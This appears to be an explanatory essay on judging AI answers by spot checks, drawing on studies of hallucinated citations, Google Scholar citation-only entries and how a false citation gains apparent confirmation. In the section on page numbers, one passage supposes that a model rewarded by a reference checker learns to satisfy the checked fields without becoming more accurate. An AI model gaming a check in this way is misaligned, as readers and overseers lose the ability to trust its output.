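Finding five well-known details correct hardly changes the risk that the unchecked details are fabricated, because even a careless answer would get all five right 86% of the time. Passed checks are good evidence about the rest of an answer only if errors tend to occur in the same answers and the checked details weren't the easy ones.

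### Do a model's errors go together?

Fabricated citations cluster by document. GPTZero found 100 in 53 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it scanned, whereas random scattering would have spread them across about 99. The counts in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* imply that slightly more than half of those 53 papers had two or more. *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing-education papers, including seven in a single paper. The *Lancet* audit covered 2.47 million papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, whereas random scattering would have spread them across about 4,040. İlter's fabrications were even more concentrated than those in these studies.

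A failed check is therefore a strong warning. In the first made-up case, finding one wrong detail raises the chance that the answer is careless from 50% to 94%, and the chance that any other detail is wrong from 16% to 28%. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes an extreme example, an article about mental health after bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references didn't exist. Checking two of them at random would have had a 99% chance of turning up at least one fake. When the journalists asked the author about the references, the first replacement list also contained works that didn't exist.

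A passed check is much weaker evidence about the unchecked references than a failed one, since most affected papers have only one or two false references. In a list of 50 references with two false ones, five random checks miss both 81% of the time. A reader would have to check 34 of the 50 for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with so few false references also account for most of the recent rise in false references.

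Clustering by paper may also come more from the authors than from the models. One author pastes in whatever a chatbot suggests, while another looks everything up, so their papers differ even if they used the same chatbot. Readers therefore can't assume the same pattern within a single chatbot answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether errors within a single answer occur together. Chakrabarti found that false claims from Qwen3 models tended to come in runs, but Chen and colleagues found that the fields of a citation often fail separately. Only 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's references with the right title were right in every field, compared with 61% of those with the right authors, so a correct title is weaker evidence than correct authors that the other fields are right.

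### Rare facts

Other studies also find that models make more mistakes on obscure subjects. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations about major depression but 28% to 29% of those about lesser-known conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. In another study, four models invented more than 80% of their citations when the prompts were about lower-income countries.

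Naser also asked ten models for references in four fields, including structural engineering and biomedical research. The real works they named were mostly famous, with a median citation count that ranged from 359 to 1,133 across the models. All ten models invented a larger share of references when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text, so this fits the idea that models recall a work better when it appears there often. But models may also favor famous works in their answers even when they can recall less famous ones equally well, so the citation counts alone can't prove that idea.

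A reader can usually tell that a subject is obscure before checking anything, so it makes sense to start with more suspicion. Correct citations about depression are poor evidence that a citation about body dysmorphic disorder in the same answer is correct.

So models seem closest to the mixed case in the table. Their errors cluster, so a failed check is evidence of other errors. But the errors also fall mostly on obscure details, so a correct famous name or title is only weak evidence that the other details are correct.

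### Would a liar give a page number?

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people who lie. The verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari and colleagues developed in the 2010s, is based on a dilemma that liars face. Detailed stories seem more believable, but a detail that investigators can check might expose the lie. A liar may therefore prefer details that are hard to check, such as "a man in a blue coat walked past", to ones that leave a record or involve a witness, such as a card payment or a phone call to a named friend.

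In experiments, truthful accounts generally contained more checkable details than false ones. The difference tended to grow when interviewers warned people that they would check their accounts, probably because honest people then added details that would help prove their story. These results are averages, so some honest people also have few checkable details to give.

Language models don't avoid checkable details as these liars do, so an answer doesn't deserve more trust for being full of such details. A model that fills in a citation from memory isn't trying to avoid exposure, and it supplies volume numbers, pages and DOIs whether or not it has learned them. In Ansari's coding of the NeurIPS citations, 33 of the 100 had an identifier that led to a different paper, as either the main or the second fault. A cautious liar would have left the identifier out, but someone who counted checkable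 details would rate these citations as more honest for including it.

The approach might apply to a model that did aim to deceive, but it could also apply without any intent, because people correct the errors they can find. Suppose a draft has 20 checkable details and 10 uncheckable ones, and 10% of each kind are wrong. The author runs a checking program and corrects the two errors it finds. Every checkable detail is now right, but on average one of the ten uncheckable details is still wrong. A later reader who checks five details will find them all correct and learn nothing about the uncheckable ones, as in the second made-up case.

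Training could have the same effect on a model. If a developer rewards a model for citations that pass a reference checker, the model may learn to get the checked fields right without becoming more accurate about what the papers found. Or it might become more careful in general, so the direction of this effect needs testing. Correct details are better evidence about the rest if nobody has specifically corrected them or trained the model to get them right.

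### Confirmation that comes from the claim itself

Two sources that agree are better than one only if the second didn't get its information from the first. For example, when a fraudster first applies for credit with a synthetic identity, the lender asks a credit bureau for the applicant's file. The bureau has none, so it creates one, even if the lender then refuses the application. The next lender finds that file, which the Federal Reserve describes as "proof" (its quotation marks) that the identity exists. That lender seems to have two pieces of evidence, the application and the file, but both came from the fraudster.

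If someone with good credit adds a synthetic identity to their account as an authorised user, the identity's new credit file often acquires that account's payment history. Fraudsters can then use established synthetic identities to make new ones look credible.

False citations can gain support in much the same way. Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson researches the subject and had published in the journal it named, but had never written the article. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that a web search then found the same title with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, in a different journal and year. The two have written together, but they didn't write that article either.

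The article also had an entry in Google Scholar, with 43 citations. Tay explains how this can happen in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. If Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. These entries are useful for counting citations to genuine works that aren't online, but they make an invented article look as if Google Scholar had found it. Other researchers may then cite it, which raises the count.

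Web search doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it replied that the article existed and cited as evidence a page from another journal that had referenced it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as false because it found a social-media post by the supposed authors, but its answer varied with the prompt.

The invented article could also pass a large audit. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a work as real if Google Scholar had an entry for it with at least three citations, even if the entry came only from other papers' references. They chose three so that a single false reference couldn't confirm itself, and because they preferred undercounting fabrications to overcounting them. This threshold is sensible for estimating a minimum, but an invented article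 with 43 citations would easily pass. They also found that references to untraceable works that already appear in Google Scholar have become much more common since 2024.

Journal publication does less to confirm a preprint's references than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. Finding a reference in both the preprint and the journal article therefore doesn't independently confirm that it is real.

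Agreement between models is useful but has a similar weakness. In Naser's test, a program classed as real 95.6% of the citations generated by at least three models, and 88.9% of those that one model repeated at least twice for the same prompt. Some of the remaining 4.4% in the first group were probably genuine too, because a web search found 8 of 75 works that the program had classed as hallucinated. But models train on much of the same text, so they can share errors. The works that appear in several models' output are probably the famous ones, so agreement doesn't help the reader judge an obscure paper that appears in only one.

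### Copied, learned or invented again?

An invented citation can spread when people copy it, search tools find it, or a model learns it in training. Models might also invent it more than once.

Ansari argues that one of the NeurIPS citations came from a language model's training data. The citation credits six authors with a paper called "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping" at a 2022 computer-vision conference, but the conference proceedings contain no such paper. The same false citation appeared in the first version of a December 2024 preprint about mapping the inside of the body with an endoscope, and the error was removed in later versions. Ansari suggests that a model was trained on the first version and reproduced the citation for the NeurIPS authors, and calls this "contamination inheritance".

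The match between the two citations is good evidence that they share an origin, but it doesn't show that a model learned the citation in training. It seems more likely that the NeurIPS authors copied it from the preprint by hand, or that an AI tool found the preprint through a web search. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 rarely got co-authors and venues right for real papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, so a model probably wouldn't remember all six names from one early version of a preprint. Tay also doubts that models learn such errors, because each makes up a tiny part of the training text, though this argument is weaker for a false citation that dozens of papers repeat.

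The Williamson citation looks more like repeated invention than copying, because the journal, year and authors vary, and copies from one source would mostly have kept the same details. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this citation, which found that the false versions combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. The study drew on 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases, so copying probably plays some part too. The author also examined ten AI-written essays on the subject, and one reference exactly matched the most common false version.

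An exact match in a new essay doesn't show whether the model learned the false reference, found it through web search or made the same predictable guess. Tay suggests testing whether models produce old, well-known false references more often than one would expect. Spennemann's *One Hundred Essays on Education Governance and Datafication written by ChatGPT 5.3* provides material for studying the references that a newer model offers. But a prompt that contains the false article's title makes the citation likely anyway, so a fair test would also need invented titles that have never circulated.

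Under any of these explanations, someone checking a reference may find ten papers that cite a work, or three chatbots that name it, all repeating one invention or making the same guess.

### Choosing what to check

Models make most of their errors on obscure details, so a reader with limited time will usually catch more by checking those first. Suppose an answer has 15 well-known details, each with a 2% risk of being wrong, and five obscure ones, each with a 30% risk. It contains 1.8 errors on average. Checking five details at random finds an average of 0.45 errors, while checking the five obscure ones finds 1.5.

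This method can't measure how accurate the answer is overall. Checking the obscure details would give an estimated error rate of 30%, when the true rate is 9%. Someone who wants to compare two models or report an error rate needs a random sample, and even that covers only the details that somebody can check.

Risk also includes the harm an error would do. In a biography, a criminal conviction is worth checking before a birthplace, even if both are equally likely to be wrong. Starting with any detail that the others depend on, such as the existence of the Tulving study, also helps. For a citation, the full author list is a better first test than the title, judging by the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

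When a source seems to confirm a detail, the reader should find out where that source got it. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a Canadian education report that cited a work which reportedly appears in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide teaches students how to format references, and its first page warns that many of its examples are fictitious. A search for the citation would have found it on the university's website, but that would not have shown that the work exists.

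The best evidence that a cited work exists is the work itself or a record its publisher supplied. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index, don't appear to create entries from references they can't match to a paper. A listing in either is therefore better evidence than a citation-only entry in Google Scholar, although loose matching can still connect a false reference to a real paper.

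Lenders look at where a person first appears, and the same check helps with articles. An invented article first appears in someone else's reference list, whereas a genuine one usually has an earlier trace, such as the publisher's page. The lack of an earlier trace is a reason to look further but doesn't prove fabrication, because indexes list some real works only from citations to them. Google Scholar lists Tay's own blog posts this way.

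An early date doesn't prove that a work is real, either. Some of the papers citing the false Williamson article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks people may have made the original error by misremembering or merging two real papers, though the citing papers come from such poor sources that their dates may be wrong.

Some details will remain unresolved, and the checker should name them in the report. For the chemist's biography, the checker could write that records confirm the birthplace, university and employer, but that a search of two archives and the chemist's published interviews found nothing about the train journey. "Three of four details confirmed" is also accurate, but readers may assume from it that the fourth is probably true. If they know which detail has no source, they can ask the author for one or leave the train journey out.
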